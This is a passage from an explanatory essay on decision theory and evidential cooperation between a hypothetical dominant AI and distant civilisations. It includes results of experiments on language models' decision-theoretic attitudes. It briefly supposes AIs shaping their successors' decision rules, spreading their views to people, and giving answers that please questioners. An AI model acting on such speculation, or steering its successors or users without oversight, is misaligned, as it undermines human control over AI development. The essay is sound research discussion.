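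Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem by offering a CDT agent a binding promise in each. She would promise to one-box if she could do so before the predictor made its prediction, because the promise would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would refuse to promise not to smoke, because that promise would do nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ in a way that even a CDT agent cares about, and someone can consistently one-box and smoke.

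None of this refutes the argument from the well-informed friend. The dispute is whether Mira should care what would happen if she defected while the others went on cooperating. CDT looks weakest when the others are exact copies who reason deterministically in identical circumstances, because then that can never happen. If they are merely similar, it can, so the friend's advice has more force. Professional philosophers lean towards CDT. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured two-boxing and 20% one-boxing, and decision theorists were especially likely to favour two-boxing. Oesterheld nonetheless finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing.

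An AI that was unsure which decision theory is right might cooperate anyway. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of language models from early 2026, quotes a remark by Brian Tomasik that choosing correctly in Newcomb's problem gains about $999,000 if one-boxers are right but only $1,000 if two-boxers are right. In a donation game against near-copies, cooperating gains $33 if EDT is right and loses $5 if CDT is right. Someone who weighed these sums would cooperate if they gave EDT more than a 13% chance of being right. With enough distant partners, a far smaller chance would suffice. A committed supporter of CDT can object that this lets a theory determine the choice because its stakes are larger, however implausible the theory is.

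### Where a CDT agent's rewriting stops

CDT agents have causal reasons to change how they will make decisions in future. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a perfectly trustworthy being tells a woman that it will copy her atom by atom tonight, and that tomorrow she will play the donation game against the copies for a thousand times the usual stakes. She follows CDT and does not care how much money her copies make. If she does nothing, she and her copies will all defect tomorrow, and she will get $5,000. But the copies don't exist yet, so they will inherit any change she makes to herself today. If she can hypnotise herself into cooperating, they will cooperate too, and she will get $38,000.

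Instead of preparing for each such game separately, she could also make one general change, so that from now on she does whatever her present self would have wanted to commit her to. Some writers call the resulting theory son-of-CDT. An agent that follows it will cooperate with copies made after the change, and one-box if the predictor studies it after the change.

A dominant AI could coordinate with its own outposts by rewriting itself to follow a new decision rule before sending them out. They would all inherit the rule, and it would still work after they had travelled too far to send a signal home.

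But rewriting itself gives the AI no reason to cooperate with civilisations it cannot affect. The AI had no influence on how they came to think, and its new code will never reach them. If they predict what it does, they must rely on physics or on general reasoning about AIs, and its decision to rewrite itself changes neither. By causal reasoning, a rule of doing favours for them would use up resources and bring nothing back, so the AI would leave it out. As Oesterheld says, this kind of commitment does not extend to agents in other parts of the multiverse.

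Oesterheld allows a possible exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The AI would then have many successors, in branches that have not yet split from one another. A commitment it makes now would physically affect all of them, so it could have a causal reason to make them cooperate. This is a weaker form of multiverse-wide cooperation, because the AI can no more affect branches that have already split off than it can affect an alien civilisation. The successors would also start with the same values, so they would gain from cooperating only if their circumstances or values later diverged. The AI's designers could cover more branches by committing earlier, including some in which a different AI ends up in control, but only if that AI kept their commitment.

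### When it is better not to know

An evidential reason to cooperate can disappear once an agent learns what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has watched people play the donation game for years and predicts their replies almost perfectly. When a player comes to post her reply, he tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She would now get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. Her choice is no longer evidence about the others, so she should defect under both EDT and CDT.

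The postal worker tells all the other players his predictions too, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. They end up with $7 or less when they could have had $38. Good news would be just as harmful, because a player who learned that everyone else had cooperated would gain $5 by defecting.

Knowing oneself too well has a similar effect. A footnote in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment on a language model, considers an agent playing against a copy that has the same probability θ of cooperating. While the agent is unsure what θ is, its own cooperation is evidence that θ is high and that the copy will cooperate too. If it has already measured θ exactly, its choice is no further evidence. The rule in the footnote implies that the agent's acausal influence is

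p − q = Var(θ) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is its best estimate of θ and Var(θ), the variance, measures how unsure it is. If 20 such copies played the donation game and each thought every value of θ equally likely, each would have an influence of 1/3, well above the threshold of 5/38, and would cooperate. Once a copy had narrowed θ down to 50% with a standard deviation of 18 points, its influence would fall just below the threshold and it would defect. A dominant AI that could study its own code might know itself much better than that.

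An EDT agent that foresaw this would pay to remain ignorant. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault, since economists generally hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off.

UDT removes the problem by having the agent choose its policy before it hears the prediction. Before going to the post office, Mira can compare cooperating whatever the postal worker says with defecting if he says that the others will defect. If the others choose policies the way she does, the unconditional policy earns everyone $38. A UDT agent adopts that policy and cooperates even after hearing that the others will defect. If everyone does this, a prediction of mass defection no longer leads people to defect.

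UDT agents still respond to what they learn. In Oesterheld's example, someone bites into an apple and finds that it tastes foul. The best policy is to throw the apple away if it tastes foul, so a UDT agent throws it away.

Updatelessness may matter even more for acausal trade. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, and an EDT agent would see paying as bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both to die. A dominant AI is in the same position as the man in the city if it has modelled a distant partner in enough detail to know that the partner will do its part. Under EDT, the AI may have no reason to do its own part, and a partner that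 can predict this will not help in the first place.

A problem called counterfactual mugging shows most clearly how updatelessness can lose an agent money. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, a UDT agent hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing back. Similarly, if the postal worker is right and the other players are not updateless, a UDT player who keeps to her policy gets $2 when she could have had $7.

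An agent has a clear reason to keep a commitment it made before the toss, but it is harder to see why an agent that has never thought about such commitments should act as though it had made one. Oesterheld notes that people have proposed justifications that do not depend on earlier commitments, but calls them more complicated and not well established.

A UDT agent also depends heavily on its starting beliefs. If an AI began by greatly overestimating how many civilisations would return its favours, it might keep doing those favours even after evidence suggested that far fewer would. Finding the best policy can be hard too. If the postal worker might report any number of cooperators from 0 to 19, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible policies for that one conversation.

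The AI may not have to choose between EDT, UDT and FDT for coordination based on similarity. Oesterheld argues that superrationality works under most non-causal theories. The choice matters more once the AI knows a lot about itself or its partners.

### What language models choose

Researchers have asked existing language models about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that models were more likely to one-box if they reasoned better about decision theory or scored higher on general tests of ability.

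Their benchmark, DTBench, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have right answers and test whether a model can reason correctly about situations involving copies or predictions of itself. Random guessing would score 40% on these questions, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to one-box, and have no right answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right. Models can therefore work out what the theories imply, but this does not determine which theory they will favour.

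Attitudes are harder to measure. Cooper went through 17 questions on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with the EDT answer. Cooper thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them, and that ordinary EDT differed from both FDT and an updateless version of EDT on only two. Cooper also pointed to questions that mix separate issues. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her design will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could say no without favouring CDT.

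*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models from seven companies, and all of them one-boxed. When the author replaced the $1 million with $1,001, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. The author suggested that a model that switches was not reasoning from principle, but a consistent EDT agent would switch too. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth about $991 under EDT and two-boxing about $1,010. Grok did this calculation and one-boxed anyway. In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke. FDT implies both one-boxing and smoking, but a sophisticated EDT agent could also do both. The author asked each question only a few times and warned that the wording may have influenced the answers.

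The Kimi experiment tested whether training can change such views by having Kimi K2.6 play games against other instances of itself. In one game, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters scored each attempt by the average points its choice earned against the choices in 15 other attempts, and reinforced those that did better than the group.

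This scoring favours defection even though the copies reason alike. If the copies hold in 90% of attempts, holding scores 0.8 points on average and slashing scores 1.8. Training therefore makes slashing more common, and as slashing spreads, all the copies do worse.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and two moved the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. Training on games that rewarded defection had changed its answers to an abstract question, though the games were nearly identical to the textbook problem. The experimenters say that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more general training,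 and that they have no good estimate of how large it might be when companies train the models they release.

Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. One commenter on the experiment doubted that such answers are real preferences, arguing that people who ask about FDT tend to like it and that a model may give the answer they expect.

### Why an AI may keep the theory it starts with

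Designers may not be able to rely on AIs to reach the right decision theory as they grow more intelligent. DiGiovanni says that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", citing Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen, who argue for this view in their funding appeal on Manifund. Their main argument is that son-of-CDT is self-consistent, so an agent that starts out leaning towards CDT can get stuck there even as it becomes more intelligent.

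An agent that judges decision theories by the one it already has tends to keep it, and it can't check its choice by measurement as it could check the distance to a star. If a CDT agent considers switching to EDT, it asks what the switch would cause. It finds that it would spend resources on distant civilisations and cause nothing in return, so it doesn't switch. If an EDT agent considers switching to CDT, it treats the switch as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are switching too, and that it will lose whatever they would have done for it. It doesn't switch either. Greater intelligence would only make each agent better at applying its own standard.

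Yudkowsky and Soares object to causal decision theory (CDT) on the ground that an agent using it would choose to stop. But the agent would switch only to son-of-CDT, which still gives it no reason to coordinate with civilisations it cannot affect, and it would then have no reason to change further.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen also think that early AIs could spread their attitudes. An AI that helps design its successors will want them to decide as it does. Most people know little about decision theory and can talk to a language model much more easily than to an expert, so humanity could come to share the models' opinions.

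The argument shows that an agent fully committed to son-of-CDT has no reason of its own to give it up, but not that AIs will have that commitment. People change their minds about decision theory after hearing arguments, and an AI that treated the question as open could do the same. So far, stronger models have been less favourable to CDT, though they may have learned this from people who write about decision theory online.

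Commercial pressure could favour son-of-CDT or move AIs towards other decision theories. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one commenter expected companies to want AIs that cooperate with their own copies, and thought son-of-CDT would be enough for that. Another replied that training copies to work together would probably push models towards EDT, UDT or FDT, since those are the main theories they have already learned under which copies cooperate.

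## Estimating how far distant decisions go with one's own

An AI whose decision theory lets it take distant choices into account still has to estimate how much evidence its own choice gives about them. With only two agents, the correlation has to be fairly strong for giving to be worthwhile. Suppose each can keep a small reward or give the other a larger one, and each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does. Oesterheld shows that an evidential reasoner should then give only if the larger reward is more than 5/3 times the smaller one.

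As in the donation game, a much weaker correlation might be enough in a large universe. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents' decisions are uncorrelated with ours, but that those of a billion others are correlated. If our cooperating raises the chance that each of the billion cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Oesterheld argues that this is unlike Pascal's mugging, in which someone accepts a terrible bet because the prize is enormous. Here the good outcome is likely, provided the distant choices are mostly independent of one another. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly holds many blue balls. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections* concedes that the comparison with Pascal's mugging would be fair for someone who saw a small chance of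 influencing everybody and a large chance of influencing nobody.

But large numbers also multiply the losses from cooperating, because agents who share one's values tend to make the same sacrifice, as with Oesterheld's suffering-reducer.

### Why the ratio matters

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) gives an example with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share one set of values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or have $3 spread evenly over the values of all million. One of the 10,000 has an influence of 0.2 percentage points on each of the others who share its values and 0.1 points on each agent who does not. If it takes the $1, its values gain about $21, of which $20 comes from like-minded agents doing the same. If it chooses the $3 instead, its values gain about $30, nearly all from agents with different values making the same choice.

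If both influences were ten times weaker and the population ten times larger, the sums would be the same, so in a large enough population only the ratio between the two influences matters. On Nguyen and Aldred's figures, the agent should keep the dollar if its influence on agents with other values is less than about a third of its influence on agents that share its values.

This ratio is called the relative correlation. It is 1 if an agent's choice gives as much evidence about the choices of agents with different values as about those of agents with the same values, and 0 if it gives no evidence about the choices of agents with different values. Nguyen and Aldred call its size highly contested, but Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

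### The case that values and reasoning vary independently

Oesterheld argues that many agents with other values will reason about cooperation as we do, because a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, whatever they are. In one thought experiment, 20 sadists play the donation game, with payoffs in hours during which they may torture a slave. If they reason alike, each gets more hours by cooperating, so there is more torture. The same reasoning would work equally well for charities trying to help more people.

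Oesterheld doubts some people's view that they are correlated only with near-copies of themselves, because decision theories as people now conceive them are compatible with a very wide range of minds. Two agents can both follow EDT while estimating probabilities by different methods and wanting different things. Oesterheld also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values.

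The case of the sadists shows that agents with different values can reason alike, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky and Tomasik are some evidence that such agents exist, but both are human, so they are little evidence about aliens. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding are probably correlated to some extent across the multiverse, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make much difference.

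Another worry is that cooperating might make some distant agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible, because someone who thinks that 0.1% of the agents who have considered the idea cooperate should raise that estimate a little on learning that one of them does. Negative correlation is also limited mathematically. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between two of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), because the variance of the total cannot be negative. For a million agents, the lower limit is about −0.00000025.

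This limit allows a negative relation between agents with different values. For example, agents might form two equal camps, with each agent always acting like its own camp and doing the opposite of the other. Their average covariance would be exactly at the lower limit, yet whenever one camp cooperated, the other would defect. It is hard to see why agents would divide this way according to their values, but ruling this out requires an argument about how they think.

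### The case that they have a common cause

DiGiovanni has sketched a model of decision-making on which agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values. One argument for this conclusion starts from the beliefs that correlation requires. An agent that cooperates for evidential reasons must believe that it has acausal influence, and a distant agent will act the same way only if it reaches a matching belief. For that, the two must not only share a decision theory but also interpret evidence in similar ways and have come across similar evidence.

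People fall well short of this standard. The same person may accept the idea of acausal influence when a friend explains it after lunch and reject it when a stranger explains it on a bad day. If such small differences can stop one person's decisions on two days from being correlated, hardly any strangers' decisions will be correlated.

When two minds match in so many respects, they most likely have a common origin. Linguists who find the same irregular verbs in two languages similarly infer a common ancestor, because coincidence would be far less likely. A common origin would usually give two minds similar values too, so most of an agent's correlated partners would already want what it wants.

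The remaining partners, which reason as the AI does but have different values, would be an unrepresentative sample. They would have come to reason that way by some unusual route, and their values might be unusual too. An AI that worked out what cooperative civilisations typically want could therefore spend its resources on values that few of its actual partners hold.

Values may also affect who thinks of multiverse-wide cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that people whose priorities conflict with other people's may think about cooperation often, and so be more likely to discover the idea early and take it seriously.

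Nguyen and Aldred expect reasoning to converge to some extent even without a common origin. If there is a single correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. But DiGiovanni argues separately that nobody can choose a decision theory just by asking which performs best, because what it means to perform better under uncertainty is part of the dispute. Evolution and competition can reward an agent for dealing well with its neighbours, but not for dealing well with civilisations that never affect it.

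A second reply is that most differences between agents may not matter. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, three agents reason very similarly but have different options, and one of them is choosing whether to clap her hands. If each describes her choice as keeping or giving money, all three face the same decision. Distant civilisations could likewise all ask whether to commit to helping the others who cooperate, however different the help would be in practice.

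*Potential Objections* bases much of its optimism on this idea. A commenter there called the claim a huge crux and was unconvinced, though they did not think it totally implausible. *Potential Objections* also mentions unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant. Describing the choice abstractly helps only if distant agents describe it the same way, and whether they do depends on how they think, which is the point in dispute. Still, a single broad commitment made after long reflection should depend less on mood and circumstance than a quick decision. The argument from fragility is therefore weaker for an AI that can think for as long as it likes.

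DiGiovanni later wrote that the original case against ECL "basically holds up" but that other questions are more important. That case gives good reason to think that the relative correlation is below 1, but it does not show how far below.

### Whether there is a right answer

The estimate may also depend on who makes it. Suppose two distant AIs somehow have each other's complete code. Neither can run the other's program to the end, because each is trying to predict the other. Each therefore relies on rules of thumb learned from studying other programs, for example that two programs with the same structure tend to give the same output.

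An AI can test these rules against what programs actually do. But to estimate its influence, it must compare what the other AI will do if the first cooperates with what it will do if the first defects, and only one of those cases will occur. Two AIs could agree on all the mathematics that either can check and still disagree about how much evidence one's choice gives about the other's.

Such a disagreement could prevent cooperation without either AI finding out. One AI considers binding itself to cooperate, predicts that the other would respond by defecting, and decides against it. The other would have cooperated in return, but it sees no commitment and does nothing. Because the first AI never tests its prediction, it doesn't discover the error and may repeat it.

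AIs with a common origin are likely to have learned the same rules of thumb, and so to agree about how closely their decisions are linked. AIs with different origins are less likely to agree, and any that estimate their influence as near zero will not cooperate on evidential grounds. This probably lowers the correlation between AIs with different origins relative to that between AIs with a common origin.

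The best reply is that very capable minds may converge on the same rules because those rules predict mathematics best, in which case they would also agree about the untested cases. Such convergence is plausible for simple comparisons but less so for predicting another superintelligence's behaviour. Neighbours could also occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, though this could upset arrangements that already work. This method would not help civilisations that never meet, because they would not see the result.

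### Turning the ratio into a weight

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more we should care about other civilisations' values if we accept ECL. The model has N civilisations. For each civilisation i, v(i) is the overlap between its values and ours. It is 0 if we are indifferent to what the civilisation wants and 1 if we care about its values as much as our own. Our acausal influence on it is c(i), the probability that it takes the action analogous to ours because we took it. We can benefit either our own values by x units, where x is less than 1, or a randomly chosen civilisation's values by 1 unit.

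Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth the average overlap to us:

f = Σv(i) / N.

We should therefore favour our own values only if x is greater than f.

With ECL, we also count what our choice says about the others. If we benefit our own values, each civilisation i becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit its own by x, which is worth v(i)x to us. The total is x Σc(i)v(i). If we benefit a random civilisation, each of the others becomes more likely, by c(i), to do the same, which is worth f to us. That total is f Σc(i). We should now favour our own values only if

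x > f × Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i).

ECL multiplies the weight on a random civilisation's values by Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i), which is our total influence divided by the part of it that falls on values we share.

To bring out the relative correlation, let a be our average influence weighted by overlap, so that civilisations that share more of our values count for more. Let b be our average influence weighted by lack of overlap, 1 − v(i). Since the overlaps add up to Nf and the lacks of overlap to N(1 − f), our influence on shared values is aNf and our influence on unshared values is bN(1 − f). Dividing their sum by aNf gives the factor

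1 + (b/a)(1 − f)/f.

Suppose there are ten civilisations, two that want exactly what we want and eight that want nothing we value. If we have 3 points of influence on each of the two and 1 point on each of the eight, our total influence is 14 points, 6 of them on the civilisations that share our values. The factor is 14/6, or about 2.3. The formula gives the same answer with f = 0.2 and b/a = 1/3.

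Finnveden estimates f by imagining what our values might become after reflection. Finnveden gives a one in three chance that they turn out fairly simple, such as a concern for pleasure, in which case perhaps a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share them. If they turn out complex instead, we would value benefits to such civilisations about 10% as much as benefits to our own. Averaging over the two cases gives an f of about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and guesses one third, which makes the factor 1 + (1/3)(0.82/0.18), or about 2.5.

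If our own values have a weight of 1, a random civilisation's values should have a weight equal to the factor multiplied by f, which is f + (b/a)(1 − f). When f is 18%, this weight is 0.18 + 0.82(b/a).

| Relative correlation (b/a) | Factor from ECL | Weight on a random civilisation's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 1 |

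Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) changes nothing if the correlation between distant decisions and our own is 0, but if it is 1, we should treat a random civilisation's values exactly like our own, however little we care about them for their own sake.

The factor is very sensitive to f. If b/a stays at one third but f falls to 1%, the factor rises to 34. The weight changes far less, falling from 0.45 to 0.34. For an agent that cares very little about alien values, the weight roughly equals the relative correlation, so it depends almost entirely on our guess at that correlation.

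Finnveden calls the numbers terrible and expects that more thought would give a factor between 1.5 and 10. With f at 18%, even a relative correlation of 1 gives a factor of only 5.6. A factor of 10 would require less overlap than Finnveden guessed, or more influence on those who don't share our values than on those who do.

Finnveden also finds it a bit shaky to assume, as the model does, that other civilisations face options similar to ours, with a similar x. Each favour goes to a random civilisation, so having more partners does not compensate for a low relative correlation. With Forethought's moral public goods, by contrast, everyone who spends on a shared aim helps all who hold it, so large numbers could make up for weak correlation.

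More is at stake if correlations are widespread, but a reader of Finnveden's post pointed out that this is not a reason to bet on correlations with agents whose values differ from ours. The additional correlations could be with agents who share our values without being exact copies of us.

### When a dominant AI is choosing

Finnveden built the model for people deciding what to work on now, for example whether to give slightly more priority to making AI share our values or to making AIs cooperate with distant civilisations. A dominant AI would be a different kind of agent, and it would be deciding how to use billions of galaxies. Both differences affect which distant agents face an analogous choice.

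The decisions of civilisations that have not yet built powerful AI probably correlate only weakly with those of a dominant AI. Their members may be as changeable as humans are, and they are choosing what to build, while the AI is choosing how to use a region it already controls. The correlation could be stronger if the AI is carrying out a commitment its designers made, because the designers would be much like the members of those civilisations.

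The closest match is probably another dominant AI that pursues its makers' values, since it would have the same kind of power and face the same question. The closest of these may be in branches of Earth's history that split off recently, where similar people built a similar system. But those AIs would mostly want what this one wants, so they raise a, the influence on shared values, and make cooperation with others less worthwhile. Nguyen and Aldred add that these near-copies have less to offer, because what they would do anyway is already good by our values. Dominant AIs built by aliens would be more useful partners, if they reason similarly.

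Misaligned AIs are the hardest case. Finnveden first assumes that people today have no relevant correlation with them, then argues that including them would at most double the factor, from 2.5 to about 5. If misaligned AIs share none of our values, they add to our total influence but not to our influence on shared values. The factor then at most doubles, as long as our total influence on them is no greater than on everyone else. Finnveden supports this limit by arguing that misaligned AIs are probably not much more numerous than civilisations with evolved values, and that people have less reason to think such AIs decide as people do.

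The final weight may not rise. If misaligned AIs make up half of all possible beneficiaries and share none of our values, the average overlap falls from 18% to 9%. Doubling the factor then only brings the weight back to 0.45.

The comparison could be reversed for a dominant AI, because a misaligned AI may resemble it more than any person does. Oesterheld suggests that two AIs explicitly based on the same decision theory may be more correlated than two humans who are not copies. If the dominant AI had twice as much total influence on misaligned AIs as on everyone else, the factor would be about 7.6 and the weight 0.68.

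AI development could also weaken the argument that a common origin brings common values. In two branches of history, the same company might train nearly the same system, but a small difference in training might give one human values and the other a desire for paperclips. Their reasoning about distant agents might still be almost identical. The likelihood of this depends on whether training can change an AI's values without changing its reasoning. The Kimi experiment gives a small reason to doubt that it can, since training the model on games that rewarded defection also changed which decision theory it favoured.

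Nguyen and Aldred note that misaligned AIs may be the agents best able to benefit us, but also among those we can influence least. Aldred expects their values to be spread more evenly over everything an agent could want. Even if a dominant AI's decisions were closely correlated with theirs, it might therefore have little idea what to give them.

### Whether an error would show

Suppose the AI estimates the relative correlation at one third and gives up 0.4 units of its own values to provide one unit to a random civilisation. By its estimate, this favour is worth 0.45 units. If a better estimate would have been 0, the favour was worth only 0.18, but nothing in the AI's region will ever reveal the loss. If the AI wrongly settles on 0, it refuses favours it should have done, and nothing in its region will reveal that mistake either.

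An AI can partly check its estimates by testing whether they are consistent. It would know it had made a mistake if they implied an average covariance below Oesterheld's lower bound, or if they implied that it was unusually well correlated with everyone and it could find nothing unusual about itself.

The AI could also run experiments in its own region by training many AIs, some with the same values and some with different ones, and recording how often each pair made the same choice in games like the donation game. If pairs with different values agreed as often as pairs with the same values, that would support a high relative correlation. But these AIs would all have the same maker, unlike distant civilisations. Agreement between other agents also differs from what one's own choice reveals. *Potential Objections* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that EDT depends on the probabilities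 an agent assigns given its own act, and that observed frequencies are only evidence about those.

Simulating alien civilisations from their origins would avoid the problem of the common maker, though it would take a great deal of computation. The AI could then see whether civilisations that reason as it does tend to want the same things. But if it learned in enough detail what such civilisations decide, it would be like a player who has talked to Oesterheld's postal worker. Under EDT, it could lose the reason to cooperate that it was trying to measure.

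## Settling terms with parties who cannot talk

Even if a dominant AI concludes that enough distant decisions are correlated with its own to make cooperation worthwhile, it must still work out what cooperating would involve. Among exact copies this is easy, because each can do whatever would be best if all of them did it. But as Armstrong wrote in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains, and the decision then becomes a negotiation. The AI and the distant civilisations cannot communicate, so each must infer what the others want and choose terms that the others, reasoning separately, would also choose.

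### Guessing what distant civilisations want

Oesterheld suggests learning about the values of distant civilisations either by treating humans as a sample or by studying the processes that shape values, mainly biological and cultural evolution, and predicting what they would produce on other planets. One species is a very small sample, and nobody can yet derive a species' morals from evolutionary theory. Oesterheld would therefore combine the methods, starting with something people value and asking whether evolution would favour it elsewhere. Caring about partners who return favours probably passes this test, since it is useful to almost any social species, but reverence for the Bible does not. The main risk is that people can think up an evolutionary reason for almost anything they value.

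People's wishes for places they will never see are more relevant here than their wishes for their own lives. Hardly anyone has studied how people feel about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld turns to research on attitudes to the distant future. In a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, participants imagined society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana. They tended to support a change if they expected it to make future people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime, poverty or technology predicted their support much less consistently. If people feel the same way about aliens, a distant civilisation that wanted to please us should perhaps focus more on its citizens' characters than on their wealth. Oesterheld treats the finding as tentative, partly because a devout Jain and a devout Salafist have different ideas of what being moral involves.

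Only civilisations that cooperate matter here, and they may be unusual. In surveys of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss these ideas, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers about ten to one, and members were more liberal and more concerned about animals than most people. But early enthusiasts often differ from later adopters, as computer users in 1970 differed from those today. The values of a civilisation that destroys itself or never leaves its home planet should also count for less, because it controls very little. Many of the remaining partners could be AIs whose values differ from those of the species that built them.

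A dominant AI could investigate all this far more thoroughly than people can. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Richard Ngo imagines a science of how civilisations develop, which he calls psychohistory after the one in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The AI would start from human history, test its theories in simulations, and gradually extend them from species like ours to stranger ones. It couldn't consider every possible civilisation separately, so it would group them by their values and willingness to cooperate.

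Ngo's toy example has only two clusters of civilisations. One cares about happiness above all, and many of its people live in virtual worlds they believe are real. The other cares about truth, and many of its people are miserable. Each could accommodate the other's aim while giving up little of its own. Ngo expects such trades to involve broad values like knowledge, individual rights or less suffering, because finer details would be too hard to predict. The best partners would be moderately different from us. A version of humanity in which the Industrial Revolution began in China would be fairly easy to model, but traditional Chinese values already have a lot of influence in our world, so the easiest gains are probably gone.

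This works only if other civilisations reach roughly the same conclusions about who exists. Ngo thinks this is more likely if a few simple principles explain most of how civilisations develop. If their methods differ, detailed trades would probably be affected most. Two civilisations might both discover that suffering is widely disliked, yet disagree about how many resources to devote to reducing it. A commenter on Ngo's essay had a more basic doubt, close to DiGiovanni's, about whether the civilisations' decisions would be linked at all. The commenter argued that real agents can only approximate FDT, and are very unlikely to do so in the same way unless they are exact copies, which would have the same values anyway.

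An AI that remained uncertain could favour aims that many civilisations probably share. Oesterheld points out that narrow loyalties often cancel out, since many people like a given nation or religion and many others dislike it. However, an agent that cares only about its own narrow aims would lose from this policy and so have no reason to join in.

### The same weights for everyone

Once the AI has a list of values, it has to combine them. Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating parties maximise one compromise utility function,

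u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' own utility functions and the λs are weights. The reason for using a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that the compromise, like each party, ranks gambles by expected utility. Assume also that whenever every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise does too. It follows that the compromise must be a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and even allows a party to give all the weight to itself.

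Treutlein (2023) proved in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the parties should all use the same weights when maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. The proof assumes that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each region, as it is for someone who wants to maximise total welfare. If everyone maximises the same sum with positive weights, no change could benefit one party without harming another. If their weights differ, and the trade-offs in each region vary smoothly, some change would benefit everybody. For example, suppose two civilisations both favour themselves, and each could still give up one unit of its own good to provide two units of the other's. If both did so, each would gain one unit.

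Equal weights, the seemingly obvious choice, have no definite meaning because a utility function has no natural scale. Multiplying all of a civilisation's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it dominate the sum of utilities.

One remedy is to give each party's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some parties worse off than if they had not compromised. A millionaire who agreed to this with a beggar would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little back.

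Another remedy is to scale the utilities so that they all have the same variance over the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, this gives every party the same voting power, and Oesterheld considers it promising. Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. Their utilities already have equal variance, so under this rule they maximise the plain sum, which gives −1 to the first player and 3 to the second. The first player gets nothing in return for its loss, because the second cannot help it any more than it would have done anyway.

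Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give every party the same expected gain. But this also requires a way to compare gains between parties, and perhaps those who contribute more should gain more. Treutlein prefers to first use a bargaining rule to choose an outcome that benefits everyone, then work out which weights would produce it.

The weights can also depend on when the parties choose them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a distant cake machine. One values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. Before they know which flavour the machines make, both benefit from agreeing to send all the cake to whoever likes it more. If the flavours are equally likely, each then expects 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. Once they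 learn that the flavour is vanilla, the strawberry lover would prefer different weights, though an updateless agent would keep the original ones.

### Two civilisations and three ways to split the gains

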